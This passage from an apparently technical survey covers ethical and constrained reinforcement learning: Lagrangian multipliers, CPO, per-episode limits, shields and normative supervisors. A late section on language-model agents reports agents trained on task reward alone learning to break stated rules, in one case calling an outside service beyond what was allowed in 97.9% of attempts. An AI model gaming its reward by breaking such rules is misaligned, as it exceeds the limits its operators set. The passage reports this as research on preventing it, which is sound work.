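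Their aim is also weaker than in the original single-agent theorem, where every optimal policy has to be ethical-optimal. They look for a weight at which at least one *Nash equilibrium* is ethical. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per agent, from which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. A game can have several of these, and some of the others can be unethical. For example, if every agent in the apple game hoards, one agent might have nothing to gain by starting to donate.

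Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems*, give a formal guarantee for a single agent with several moral values in a fixed order. They combine multi-objective learning with linear programming to create an environment in which the agent puts the highest value first, then the next, and so on. In their example, a self-driving car has the values of safety, achievement (its own task) and comfort, and learns different behaviour depending on their order. They also measured how the computation needed for the guarantee changes as the number of values increases.

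### Moral rewards learned from people or set by hand

Many designers learn moral rewards from people or choose them by hand, and don't calculate a weight. The Pac-Man experiment by Noothigattu and colleagues (2019) is an early example. Knoks and Slavkovik describe how it combined two policies:

- For one policy, *inverse reinforcement learning* worked out a reward from demonstrations of good behaviour, and the agent then learned to maximise it. Of the learned weights, the largest in size was −0.97, for eating a ghost.
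- The other policy maximised the ordinary game score, with 10 points for a dot, 500 for clearing all the dots, 200 for eating a scared ghost and −500 for running into one that wasn't scared.

In *policy orchestration*, a third component, the *orchestrator*, decides at each moment which of the two policies controls Pac-Man. One setting determines how much weight the orchestrator gives each policy, and changing that setting produces either a Pac-Man that eats no ghosts or one that scores more points.

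That setting plays the same role as an ethical weight, but there is no calculated threshold above which it guarantees good behaviour. Switching between policies also adds a risk, because neither policy accounts for the other. The task policy might take a courier into the kind of packed square that can trap a myopic governor, and the ethical policy would then take over too late. With one merged reward, the agent would learn to avoid the square.

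A recent example of a penalty set by hand is in Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *The Ethical Decision Head*. They propose a component that takes over a self-driving car when braking can't prevent a collision. It chooses between staying on course, swerving left and swerving right. The total reward is

$$0.3\,R_{\text{base}} + 0.7\,R_{\text{learned}} + \lambda R_{\text{explicit}},$$

where $R_{\text{base}}$ covers basic safety, $R_{\text{learned}}$ comes from people's judgements, and $\lambda$ is either 0 or 1. One version of the explicit term, which Mbrice and colleagues call Kantian, is −100 if the car swerves and injures a pedestrian. They say that this penalty is large enough to ensure that the car never deliberately uses pedestrians as obstacles "under any weighting configuration".

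We can check this claim against the bound above. In their tests, the car makes a single decision and its inputs include the number of pedestrians in each direction, so a harmful swerve always incurs the full penalty of 100. They clip the learned reward to between −3 and 3 and multiply it by 0.7, so it can favour a swerve by at most 4.2. To offset the remaining 95.8, the base reward, which is multiplied by 0.3, would have to favour the swerve by more than 319. A penalty of 100 is therefore enough as long as the base reward stays well below that.

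The claim is still false as stated. With the default $\lambda = 0$, there is no penalty. With $\lambda = 1$, a weight above about 16.7 on the learned reward would let that reward alone outweigh the penalty. More importantly, comparing the penalty only with the size of the other rewards leaves out the probability of harm. Mbrice and colleagues intend the component for driving that unfolds over many steps, where a manoeuvre might injure someone one time in a thousand, making the expected penalty only 0.1. For the courier, a penalty of 100 works if route B averages 0.1 violations, but at 0.001 violations B is still worth 7.9, well ahead of C.

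The formula also has little to do with using people as a means. It penalises every swerve that injures someone, even one equivalent to pulling the lever in the trolley problem, where the death is a side effect. Staying on course never incurs the penalty, however many people are in the way.

Mbrice and colleagues report no test of the penalty itself. In their main experiment, they trained the car on human preferences and checked whether it minimised casualties. It chose the right action in 42.5% of the test scenarios, compared with a peak of 90.3% when they trained it on the environment's reward without human feedback. They conclude that people reward self-sacrifice over saving the most lives, and that the car learned this preference accurately.

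The evidence for that conclusion is weak. The preferences came from two people, and the 42.5% figure represents only 17 of 40 test scenarios. Swerving left was correct in half of all 200 scenarios, so a car that always swerved left would probably have scored higher, but the trained car never swerved left. Mbrice and colleagues also found that the learned reward had overfitted to noise in the preferences. The experiment does illustrate that, with a learned moral reward, a designer may not be able to tell a genuine moral preference from a training failure.

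### Objections to ranking values

Knoks and Slavkovik think the ordered-values approach fits moral philosophy better than the Pac-Man experiment does. It has the separate moral rewards that they require, and it can represent several kinds of moral reason. But they object to its fixed order of values. If saving a drowning child means breaking a promise to meet a friend for dinner, the child's welfare matters more than the promise. A serious promise, though, might matter more than someone's welfare if the harm is only a minor inconvenience. A fixed order can't represent both judgements.

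A designer could answer this by dividing the values more finely, so that serious promises rank above minor harms, and minor harms above casual promises. This might be manageable for a delivery robot with a few predictable conflicts. However, the designer has to anticipate every case where the ranking should reverse, and each extra value adds to the computation. The ranking also remains absolute, so the slightest risk to a higher value outweighs any benefit to a lower one.

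Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues include achievement among the car's ethical values. Knoks and Slavkovik also object to this, because they treat morality and self-interest as separate domains and count an agent's success at its own task as self-interest. The ordered-values approach can't rank achievement first, but can rank it above other values. Knoks and Slavkovik conclude that the approach sometimes trains an agent to behave immorally, because the agent will sacrifice a moral value to its task.

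How serious this objection is depends on which values rank below achievement. A car that makes its passengers slightly less comfortable to arrive on time is hardly immoral, and comfort is arguably no more a moral value than achievement. The objection would be much stronger if honesty or fairness ranked below achievement. Designers can avoid it by always putting the task last, as in the original two-part embedding, but then the car would have to accept any delay, however long, for the smallest gain in comfort.

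## Training a learner to a violation limit and testing it

An engineer who doesn't need ethics to take strict priority over the task may accept a few violations, such as an average of 0.1 per delivery, and want the policy that earns the most task reward within that limit. A planner can find that policy by linear programming, which requires a model of the environment. A learner starts without one, so the engineer can't tell in advance which penalty for violations would keep it within the limit. *Lagrangian training* adjusts the penalty while the learner trains.

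### Adjusting the penalty during training

The learner maximises its task reward minus $\lambda$ for every violation. The number $\lambda$, called the *Lagrange multiplier*, does the same job as an ethical weight. After each round of training, the program measures the average number of violations per run, $\hat{C}$, compares it with the limit $d$ and updates the multiplier:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(\hat{C} - d)\big)$$

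The multiplier rises when the average is over the limit and falls when it is under, at a rate set by the step size $\eta$. The multiplier can't fall below 0, because a negative penalty would reward violations.

Suppose the courier has an average limit of 0.1, $\lambda$ starts at 0, $\eta$ is 1, and the robot finds the best route for the current multiplier in every round.

1. With no penalty, the robot takes route A, which averages 0.5 violations. The excess is 0.4, so $\lambda$ rises to 0.4.
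2. Route A stays the best choice until $\lambda$ passes 5, so the multiplier climbs by 0.4 a round and reaches 5.2 after 13 rounds.
3. Route A is now worth 10 − 2.6 = 7.4 and route B is worth 8 − 0.52 = 7.48. The robot switches to B, which averages exactly 0.1, and the multiplier stops moving.

If task values were ten times as large, the multiplier would climb for longer, so the engineer doesn't have to recalculate a weight whenever the scale changes. But the robot found the right penalty by breaking the limit. With 100 deliveries in each round, it would commit about 650 violations in the first 13 rounds, although the limit allowed only 130.

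Most practical systems learn separate estimates of future reward and future violations, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. The program can then change the multiplier without changing what either estimate measures.

In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) show how badly a fixed penalty can do by comparison. They trained a simulated four-legged robot to run in a wide circle while staying inside a narrower safe zone. With a penalty of 1, the robot's violations were enormous, and with a penalty of 5, it avoided violations but never learned to earn any reward.

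Starting the multiplier high does not reliably fix this. In simpler tasks, a starting value of 1,000 kept the learner within its limit but substantially reduced its reward. Achiam and colleagues add that the multiplier can fall while the robot is harmless and then be too low when the robot learns something new. Their four-legged robot roughly kept to its limit until it learned to run, around the 350th round of training, and its violations then rose faster than the multiplier could.

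### Limiting each update

*Constrained policy optimisation* (CPO), the method that Achiam and colleagues propose, recalculates the penalty from scratch at every update instead of adjusting the old one. Each update has four steps:

1. Run the current policy and estimate how small changes to it would affect task reward and violations.
2. Consider only policies close to the current one, where the estimates should still be accurate. A number $\delta$ limits how far the action probabilities may move on average.
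3. Among those policies, pick the one with the highest estimated reward whose estimated violations are within the average limit.
4. If none is within the limit, ignore the reward and take a step that only reduces violations.

Achiam and colleagues prove that if the program solves the third step exactly, the new policy's expected discounted violations $J_C$ satisfy

$$J_C \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

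Here $\epsilon$ is the largest change in expected violations, in any state, from following the new policy for one step and then the old one. An update can overshoot the limit by at most the second term.

This guarantee covers every policy during training, whereas the ordinary multiplier rule only guarantees that the policy will satisfy the limit once training has converged. However, the guarantee is often too loose to be useful. With $\delta = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the possible overshoot is about $1{,}400\,\epsilon$. If $\epsilon$ is 0.1, that allows a discounted total of 140 violations above the limit, but a robot that commits at most one per step can't exceed a total of 100.

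In the experiments, CPO did much better than its guarantee, holding violations close to the limit in every task, while the multiplier method often exceeded it or became too cautious. The program for large neural networks only approximates the update, so Achiam and colleagues recommend a safety margin. In most of their tasks, they counted toward the limit both being in an unsafe state and the predicted probability of entering one soon.

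According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), Lagrangian methods kept to their limits more consistently than CPO in later tests in Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks, but neither approach guarantees that an individual run is safe.

Lagrangian methods need careful tuning too. One refinement also adjusts the multiplier according to how fast violations are changing. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026), which proposes a competing method, tested this refinement on a simulated pushing task. Reducing one setting from 1 to 0.001 raised the violation rate from 51% to 99.8%. In a second task, the rate was at least 99.8% at every setting tested.

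### Guarantees for the policy that the robot will use

At an average limit of 0.3, the courier's multiplier may never settle. Route A raises it by 0.2 and route B lowers it by 0.2. If it reaches 4.9, the robot takes A, the multiplier rises to 5.1, the robot takes B, and the multiplier returns to 4.9. Over many rounds the robot takes each route half the time, which is the best mixture for this limit. But an engineer who stops training when the multiplier is 4.9 gets a robot that always takes route A and averages 0.5 violations.

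In *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) point out that many earlier proofs don't address this problem. Those proofs add up the excess violations over all training episodes, so a very safe episode cancels an unsafe one. The alternating courier has an excess of 0.2 in one round and −0.2 in the next, which adds up to zero even though the courier breaks the limit in half its rounds.

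Müller and colleagues count only the episodes that exceed the limit. They prove that the total excess grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so the average excess shrinks towards zero. Their method adds a small reward for randomness and pulls the multiplier slightly towards zero in each round, which damps the oscillation. The reward for randomness could lead the courier to settle on a policy close to an even mixture of A and B. The proof applies to problems small enough to list every state, and early episodes can still break the limit. *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (2024) strengthens the result for task reward by proving that the total loss over $T$ episodes grows only in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$.

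Engineers usually install the final policy from training rather than an average of all the policies. In *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs*, Tran, Huynh and colleagues (2026) prove that this final policy comes close to earning the best reward and to meeting the limit, and they extend the result to some problems with very many states. Their proof also requires less training than before. In small problems, halving the permitted error now multiplies the number of episodes by up to $2^6$ (64), down from up to $2^{14}$ (16,384), ignoring logarithmic factors.

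Both teams assume that some policy averages fewer violations than the limit. No policy can average fewer than zero violations, so their guarantees don't cover a limit of zero. Learners can still be trained towards zero, but an engineer who wants an absolute prohibition can't rely on these proofs.

Engineers can also measure how far a learner exceeds the limit before its behavior settles. The benchmark *CRAX* (2026) reports the average overshoot during training divided by the limit. At an average limit of 0.1, the courier's first 26 rounds, half on route A and half on route B, would score 2 because the average overshoot is twice the limit.

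### Limits on the average and limits in each run

All of these guarantees concern expected violations, so, like the duty tolerance, they can hide large differences between runs. Suppose two courier robots both have a task value of 8:

| Robot | Runs with a violation | Violations in each of those runs | Average per run | Runs with more than one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 10% | 1 | 0.1 | 0% |
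| Erratic | 2% | 5 | 0.1 | 2% |

Both meet an average limit of 0.1. Only the steady robot meets a limit of one violation in each run.

Researchers in multi-objective learning express the difference by where they apply the utility function $u$, which turns task value and violations into one number. If $G$ is the pair of totals from a single run, the two options are

$$u\big(\mathbb{E}[G]\big) \quad \text{and} \quad \mathbb{E}\big[u(G)\big].$$

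The first is the *utility of the expected return*, found by averaging the returns over runs and then applying $u$ to the average. The second is the *expected utility of the return*, found by applying $u$ to each run's return and then averaging the results. The two are always equal if $u$ is a weighted sum, but can differ otherwise.

Let the utility $u$ equal the task value if there is at most one violation, and 0 if there are more. The utility of the expected return is 8 for both robots, because their expected number of violations, 0.1, is below the limit of 1. The expected utility is 8 for the steady robot and 0.98 × 8 = 7.84 for the erratic one.

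*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) recommends judging a policy by its average result when the same user runs it many times and the results accumulate. *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (2024) gives the opposite case of a medical treatment that trades a cure against side effects, where each patient cares about their own outcome, not the average over patients.

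A third option is to apply the utility function at every step and add up the results. *It's a matter of timescale* (2026) describes this as appropriate when a dangerous combination at one moment is bad in itself. It wouldn't help with a limit of one violation per run, because whether a violation breaks that limit depends on earlier steps.

Maximising expected utility still doesn't impose a hard limit on each run. If the erratic robot were slightly faster, with a task value of 8.2 in its good runs, its expected utility would be 0.98 × 8.2 = 8.04, higher than the steady robot's. The extra speed in 98% of runs would outweigh breaking the limit in the other 2%. To enforce the limit in every run, an engineer could add a count of violations so far to the state and forbid every state where the count is two. The forbidden-state test would then apply, with its usual drawback of rejecting every policy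 with any chance of a second violation.

A less strict option keeps the multiplier but changes what it penalises. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) raises the multiplier when the share of runs over budget is above a chosen rate and lowers it when the share is below that rate. The budget covers resources rather than ethical violations, but the same rule could limit the share of deliveries with more than one near miss.

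### Four training methods in Craftax

Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, a preprint, tested whether the choice between average and per-run limits matters in practice. They used Craftax, a survival game in which an agent gathers resources, fights and builds tools. They added three dilemmas in which the unethical action should help the agent score:

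- *No Killing* forbids killing cows, bats and snails, which are easy food. Growing plants is an alternative.
- *Sustainability* allows eight units of wood per run and counts each further unit as a violation.
- *Proportional Force* forbids killing a hostile creature more than five tiles away.

They compared four ways of training:

1. A fixed penalty for each violation. In some versions, the run also ended after the first or fourth violation.
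2. A weighted sum of game reward and penalties, with five different weights.
3. Lagrangian training, with average limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 violations per run.
4. The expected utility of each run. The utility gives almost full credit for the game score while violations are within the per-run limit and almost none once they exceed it.

The fourth method rewards each step by how much it changes the utility of the run so far, and the agent observes its running totals. Singh and colleagues did 183 training runs, with three random seeds for each setting. They then tested every agent without penalties or early endings and counted every violation, including repeat killings of the same kind of creature, which Craftax's own achievement records would have missed.

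The methods looked the same when compared only on averages. In No Killing, the unconstrained agent scored about 37 and killed a harmless creature in 95% of runs. Reducing violations almost to zero lowered every method's score by between 5.2 and 6.2 points, or about 16%. At looser settings, the methods had the same trade-off between average score and average violations.

The table compares three No Killing agents, using about 2,400 test runs for each method. The agents had similar average scores but differed in their worst runs.

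| Training method | Average score | Average violations in the worst tenth of runs | Runs with more than one violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility, limit of one per run | 34.2 | 1.04 | 0.4% |
| Lagrangian, average limit of 0.5 | 34.3 | 1.14 | 1.3% |
| Weighted sum, weight 0.1 | 35.3 | 2.20 | 13.8% |

The gap between the first two rows is small in absolute terms, about 10 runs out of 2,400 compared with about 31. The Lagrangian agent was also trained to limit its average to 0.5 violations per run, and its published violation counts imply that it averaged about that. Its training did not specifically discourage a second violation in the same run. A Lagrangian agent trained to limit the share of runs with more than one violation would have been a fairer comparison.

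The gap to the weighted sum is much larger, partly because the weighted-sum agent committed more violations overall, 0.0030 per step compared with 0.0017 for the expected-utility agent. It would probably have had worse bad runs even if both agents had spread their violations in the same way. Along the shared trade-off, a higher score comes with more violations, so the weighted-sum agent's higher score is a disadvantage in the worst runs, although Singh and colleagues say it makes the comparison favour that agent.

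A comparison with a more heavily penalized weighted-sum agent gives better evidence for the expected-utility method. That agent scored only 32.9 and still averaged 1.18 violations in its worst tenth of runs, doing worse than the expected-utility agent on both measures. Showing a weighted-sum agent its running totals made little difference, so the extra information alone doesn't explain the expected-utility agent's advantage.

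The method still lets the agent risk a second killing for a higher score. For a run that scores 34, a second killing reduces the utility by about 35. An action that adds 2.5 points, roughly the gain from a killing in this dilemma, is therefore worthwhile if it has less than about a 7% risk of leading to a second killing. Singh and colleagues say their objective stops good runs from compensating for bad ones. It penalizes bad runs much more heavily, but because it averages utilities, it can't prevent this completely.

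The results for the other two dilemmas are less useful. In Proportional Force, even the unconstrained agent almost never committed a violation. In Sustainability, the worst tenth of runs averaged 1.14 violations for the expected-utility agent and 3.73 for the Lagrangian agent, but one seed collapsed. The expected-utility agent reportedly committed more than one violation in 10% of runs. If that were 10% of all runs, the worst tenth would average at least 2 violations, not 1.14. Both figures could be right if they are averages over seeds and one seed produced most of the bad runs.

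The results for No Killing also appear inconsistent. The share of the expected-utility agent's runs with at least one violation is 48% in one table and 56% in another. The second table gives 48% for the Lagrangian agent, so the first may contain a misplaced entry. The discrepancy does not affect the share of runs with more than one violation, but three seeds in one game are a narrow basis for a general conclusion.

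Singh and colleagues defend per-run limits by pointing out that good conduct in one run doesn't undo harm in another. Good conduct later in the same run doesn't undo the harm either. The expected-utility agent committed slightly more violations per step than the Lagrangian agent (0.0017 versus 0.0016), so it spread the killing more evenly without reducing it. An even spread is better when several harms to the same person are worse than one harm each to several people, as they might be for a home-care robot that spends each run with one client. It matters less for a courier that passes different pedestrians all day.

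### What a clean test can establish

A trained policy comes without a proof that it stays within its limit, so an engineer has to test it. Suppose the courier completes $n$ independent test deliveries without a violation. If a fraction $p$ of deliveries contain violations, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

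The approximation works because $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. So the engineer can put an upper bound of about 1% on the rate after 300 clean runs, and about 0.125% after 2,400. The engineer would need about three million clean deliveries to show that fewer than one delivery in a million contains a violation.

Any violations in the test raise the bound. The expected-utility agent had roughly ten bad runs in 2,400 in No Killing, which gives an observed rate of 0.4% and an upper bound of about 0.7%. Those runs were pooled from three separately trained agents, so an engineer who wanted to install one of them would have only about 800 relevant runs. A fourth agent trained the same way might behave differently.

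This calculation bounds the share of runs with violations, not the average number of violations per run. After 2,400 clean runs, 0.12% of runs could still contain 100 violations each, an average of 0.12 violations per run. To bound the average, the engineer needs to know the maximum number of violations a single run can contain.

The bound also holds only for the conditions in the test. If all the test deliveries took place on dry weekdays, the bound doesn't apply to a wet Saturday when a football crowd fills the square. Exhaustive checking can cover every run of a model, but it has the same weakness if the model leaves out the crowd.

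Repeated testing can also make the bound unreliable. A policy that commits violations in 0.125% of runs has a 5% chance of passing a 2,400-run test. If an engineer keeps retraining until a policy passes, and every policy is this bad, the chance of a pass within 20 tests is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%. The engineer should run a fresh test on the policy that passes before trusting the bound.

### Separate costs in language-model training

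Language-model developers have adopted the same split between reward and cost. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) describes Safe RLHF, a method by Dai and colleagues that learns a reward model from judgements of which response is better and a cost model from judgements of which is less safe. Ideally, every response would stay below a cost limit, but this is hard to achieve with neural networks, so researchers usually limit the expected cost and train with a multiplier. *Every Sample Counts* (2026) argues that this meets requirements only on average. It instead applies a constraint to each training example, and reports fewer extreme violations on small fine-tuning tasks, including one in which models call software tools.

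*Group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), a common training method, can also cancel the effect of raising the multiplier $\lambda$. It generates several responses to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average score from each response's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four responses do the task equally well but one of them is unsafe, so their scores are 1, 1, 1 and $1-\lambda$. After the division, the unsafe response scores −1.73 whether $\lambda$ is 0.1 or 100.

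*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) identifies a more general version of this problem. When the program combines reward and costs before standardising them, changing one multiplier also changes the relative influence of every other term. *SafeDojo* (2026), which trains a robot-control model, avoids this by standardising reward and cost separately before applying the multiplier.

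*Safety as a Budget* (2026) adds that the program may mismeasure the level of harm. If an automatic scorer's estimate is two percentage points too low, the multiplier will stop rising while the true rate is still two points over the limit. The remedy is to correct the scorer using a few hundred labeled responses. With that correction and separate reward and safety signals, the rate of harmful responses from a model that handles images and text fell from 8.9% to 4.8% in held-out tests, and it fell in every seed. This is encouraging evidence for the method, but the model answered prompts rather than acting over many steps.

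Keeping separate task and hazard scores for an agent achieves little if training uses only one of them. *Beyond Task Completion* (Kang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) defines both scores for an agent that operates a computer, and first trains it on examples of safe behaviour. The reinforcement learning stage then rewards only task completion. Task success rose from 49.72% to 54.17%, while the rate at which the agent avoided attacks fell from 66.30% to 64.30%. *SafeSearch* (2025), which trains agents that search the web, includes a safety signal in reinforcement learning. It judges the final answer and also penalises unsafe search queries.

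The best evidence for agents comes from *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (Shen, 2026), which uses office and computing tasks where breaking a stated rule earns more reward than any permitted approach, although the agent can always complete the task within the rules. In one task, an agent can finish more jobs by making more calls to an outside service than its instructions allow. A program checks the full record of each run for violations and measures the useful work separately.

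When Shen trained a small language model on task reward alone, it learned to break the rules. In one experiment, violations were profitable in only a quarter of the training tasks, but after 128 updates the agent committed a profitable violation in 97.9% of attempts on the outside-service task.

Shen then subtracted 1 from the reward of any run that contained a violation. The agent trained this way on resource tasks also did better on 32 unfamiliar tasks in which the rules about evidence and approval changed partway through. It completed 89.1% of attempts without a violation, compared with 53.1% for the agent trained on task reward alone. Both agents did all the required work, so the penalised agent didn't avoid violations by doing less of it.

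This is a large improvement, but about one attempt in nine still contained a violation. The test was also small, with one researcher testing one model, and the percentages are consistent with 57 and 34 successes out of 64 attempts. The method uses a fixed penalty instead of an adjustable multiplier, so it sets no violation limit for the agent to meet. A run loses 1 point whether it contains one violation or ten, so an agent that has already broken a rule loses no more points by breaking another.

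## Giving a learner norms written in logic

Many real norms make finer distinctions than Shen's flat penalty. The courier's operator might have three:

1. Do not pass within a metre of a person.
2. That rule does not apply to the customer who is collecting the parcel.
3. After passing too close to someone, report it.

To express these norms as numerical penalties, the operator has to choose a penalty for every combination of circumstances. Ten yes-or-no circumstances give 1,024 combinations, and an eleventh doubles the total. In logic, each norm is one rule, and the operator can add a fourth without rewriting the first three.

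### Rules that allow exceptions

*Deontic logic* is the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition. It is *defeasible* if further information can overturn a conclusion. Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2022), in *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies*, use a defeasible version, in which the operator's norms look like this:

$$\text{person} \Rightarrow_O \neg\text{close} \qquad \text{customer} \leadsto_O \text{close} \qquad \text{close} \Rightarrow_O \text{report}$$

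The double arrow means that an obligation normally follows. The wavy arrow marks a *defeater*, which blocks a conclusion without creating the opposite duty, so the robot may approach the customer but doesn't have to. The logic also has strict rules, which have no exceptions, and a ranking that settles conflicts between rules. *Constitutive* rules define what counts as what. For example, steering left counts as passing close if someone is within a metre on the left. Without such rules, a robot that can only steer and brake could not apply the norm "do not pass close".

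To prove an obligation, a theorem prover finds a rule that supports it, then checks that every rule for the opposite either does not apply or is overridden by a stronger rule. Proof time grows only linearly with the size of the rule set, and the proof shows why the robot had the obligation.

### Shields

A *shield* is a program that checks each action a learner proposes and replaces any that would break a rule. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), by Alshiekh and colleagues, shows how to build one automatically from a rough model of the learner's surroundings and a rule written in linear temporal logic, a language for describing what happens over time. Such a rule might forbid choosing the same action in three consecutive states, an example given in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024).

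The construction treats the surroundings as an opponent in a game. It finds every situation from which the robot can obey the rule whatever happens, and permits only actions that lead to such situations. This largely answers the objection that filters are myopic. If every way out of a packed square breaks a rule, the shield also blocks the street leading into it. But the shield is as strict as the forbidden-state test, so it would also restrict the courier to route C.

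The engineer writes both the rule and the model. If the model leaves nothing out, the rule holds in every run, including training runs. Alshiekh and colleagues call the need for a model the main downside of their method, shielding, but argue that it is unavoidable when an action's safety depends on the situation. In their experiments, shielded learners did at least as well as unshielded ones, and in most cases learned better.

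*Follow the STARs* (2025) gives another reason to enforce a rule from outside the policy. If engineers build the rule into training, they have to produce a new policy whenever the rule, the environment or the reward changes.

Shields of this kind are poorly suited to repair duties, which apply once another duty has been violated. If the rule is "never pass too close to anyone, and report every near miss", one near miss makes the whole rule false for the rest of the run, whether or not the robot reports the near miss, so the shield has nothing left to enforce.

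### A supervisor that applies the norms at every step

Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, in *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, first presented an alternative to precomputed shields in 2021. Their *normative supervisor* works out which actions are permitted while the agent runs:

1. The agent passes on the facts of its situation and a list of possible actions.
2. A translator turns these into logic and adds the constitutive rules that apply.
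3. A theorem prover identifies the forbidden actions, and the supervisor removes them.
4. The learned policy picks the remaining action with the highest expected reward.

An engineer can therefore change the norms without retraining the agent.

If every action is forbidden, the supervisor scores each one to find the least bad. It assumes that the action is obligatory, then subtracts the number of rules this assumption defeats from the number that apply. The policy chooses among the actions with the highest score.

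This score ignores how serious each norm is. Suppose a courier can avoid hitting a pedestrian only by crossing a flower bed and stopping in a bus lane. Hitting the pedestrian breaks one norm and swerving breaks two, so the supervisor would have the courier hit the pedestrian. *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (2023) builds a supervisor from weak constraints, which are rules that a solution can break by incurring a penalty. An engineer could give the more serious norm a higher penalty, but this brings back some of the numbers that logic was meant to avoid.

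### The Pac-Man experiments

Neufeld and colleagues tested the supervisor on the game that Noothigattu and colleagues had used. Pac-Man moves through a maze with 97 food pellets and two ghosts, one blue and one orange. When Pac-Man eats a power pellet, the ghosts become "scared" and he can eat them. The "vegan" norm forbids eating either ghost, and the "vegetarian" norm forbids eating only the blue one. The supervisor can't predict where the ghosts will go, so it blocks any move that could lead to Pac-Man eating a forbidden ghost.

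The table shows the 2022 results for a policy that had learned to hunt ghosts, over 1,000 games for each set of norms.

| Norms | Games won | Average score | Blue ghosts eaten per game | Orange ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.9% | 1,608 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Vegan | 90.7% | 1,210 | 0.023 | 0.02 |
| Vegetarian | 89.3% | 1,344 | 0 | 0.79 |
| Vegan, and keep off power pellets | 13.9% | 28 | 0 | 0 |
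| Vegan, and keep out of the areas around them | 0% | −175 | 0 | 0 |

The vegan norm cut the number of ghosts eaten from about 1,740 to 43. In the 2021 tests Pac-Man never broke the same norm, but 100 games are too few to rule out a violation rate of up to about 3%. Neufeld and colleagues prove that only two positions leave vegan Pac-Man without a permitted move. Either scared ghosts block both ways along a corridor, or a scared ghost blocks the only way out of a dead end.

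Noothigattu and colleagues' trained agent ate only three ghosts in 100 games, or 0.03 per game, so these tests don't show that logic prevents more violations than learning does. The supervisor's advantage is that an engineer can read the norm, change it and look up why each violation happened.

The last two rows show the weakness of a filter that the policy was trained without. Pac-Man can win without eating a power pellet, but it rarely won when a norm forbade eating them. If the policy ranks moving onto a pellet first and stopping second, the filter makes Pac-Man stand still, possibly until a ghost eats it. Using a shield during training avoids much of this problem because the policy learns from the results of the shield's overrides.

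Two further tests added exceptions to the norm. In the first, Pac-Man could eat any ghost after its first violation, and it broke the norm 55 times in 1,000 games but ate 97 ghosts. In the second, a first violation permitted eating only ghosts of the same colour, and Pac-Man broke the norm 57 times and ate 68 ghosts. Neufeld and colleagues say that violations were significantly more frequent than under the plain vegan norm, and suggest that the points for extra ghosts had taught Pac-Man to get into positions where eating one was unavoidable. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for an increase is weak, because chance alone would typically make two such counts differ by about 10, and these exceed the vegan count of 43 by only 12 and 14.

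The supervisor can also handle repair duties. Neufeld and colleagues adapted a puzzle by Forrester, in which Smith must not murder Jones but, if he does, must do so gently. Their version requires Pac-Man to stand still if it is going to eat a ghost. They applied this rule to one recorded position in which every move was forbidden. With the rule added, moving east or west broke two norms and stopping broke one, so the supervisor recommended stopping. This demonstrates the logic on a single case, but doesn't test how often it would help.

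### Rewards that follow a rule

Neufeld used a theorem prover to set penalties during training and tested the approach with a norm requiring Pac-Man to be benevolent at all times. Further rules classified eating a person as not benevolent and specified what eating the ghost counts as. The training method couldn't handle the full game, so the agent played in a miniature maze with one ghost.

The *restraining bolt*, which De Giacomo and colleagues introduced in 2019, uses an automaton instead of a theorem prover. According to AIhub, a website about AI research, the name comes from a device that curbs the behaviour of droids in *Star Wars*. The designer writes a rule in a version of linear temporal logic for runs that end, and a program converts it into an *automaton*, which has a few states and moves between them as events occur. For the duty to report near misses, it could work like this:

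- The automaton starts in the state "clear".
- A near miss moves it to "report due".
- A report moves it back to "clear".
- If the delivery ends while a report is due, the learner loses points.

The learner observes the automaton's state along with its own, which gives it the memory required for this duty. An ordinary learning algorithm can then maximise the total reward. If the time spent reporting lowers the courier's reward by 0.5, any penalty above 0.5 for not reporting makes reporting the better choice (ignoring discounting).

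The penalty follows the 2024 version by Neufeld and colleagues, which also covers exceptions and obligations with deadlines. If each norm has its own automaton and penalty, breaking the first norm doesn't cancel the duty to report.

The designer writes the norms and also sets the penalties for breaking them, except in the 2025 version by Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, which derives the penalties from a priority order. A restraining bolt doesn't block any actions, so the learner can break a norm during training. Even after training, it has an incentive to comply only if the penalties are high enough. The bolt's guarantee is therefore weaker than a shield's, but it doesn't need a model of the environment.

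### Constraining each improvement to a policy

Makarova and Abbas's method looks for the best policy that satisfies a formula in a logic of what an agent "sees to". Obligations in this logic can include a probability, such as "see to it that, with probability at least 0.85, the robot reaches the goal without first entering a hazard". The engineer writes the formula and chooses the threshold. Makarova and Abbas note that such thresholds in engineering often come from studies of how frequently components fail.

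Let $\lambda$ be the threshold and $x_s$ the probability of satisfying the formula from state $s$ under the current policy. The algorithm starts with a policy that meets the threshold, then goes through the states one at a time:

1. Calculate the value of the current policy and the probabilities $x_s$.
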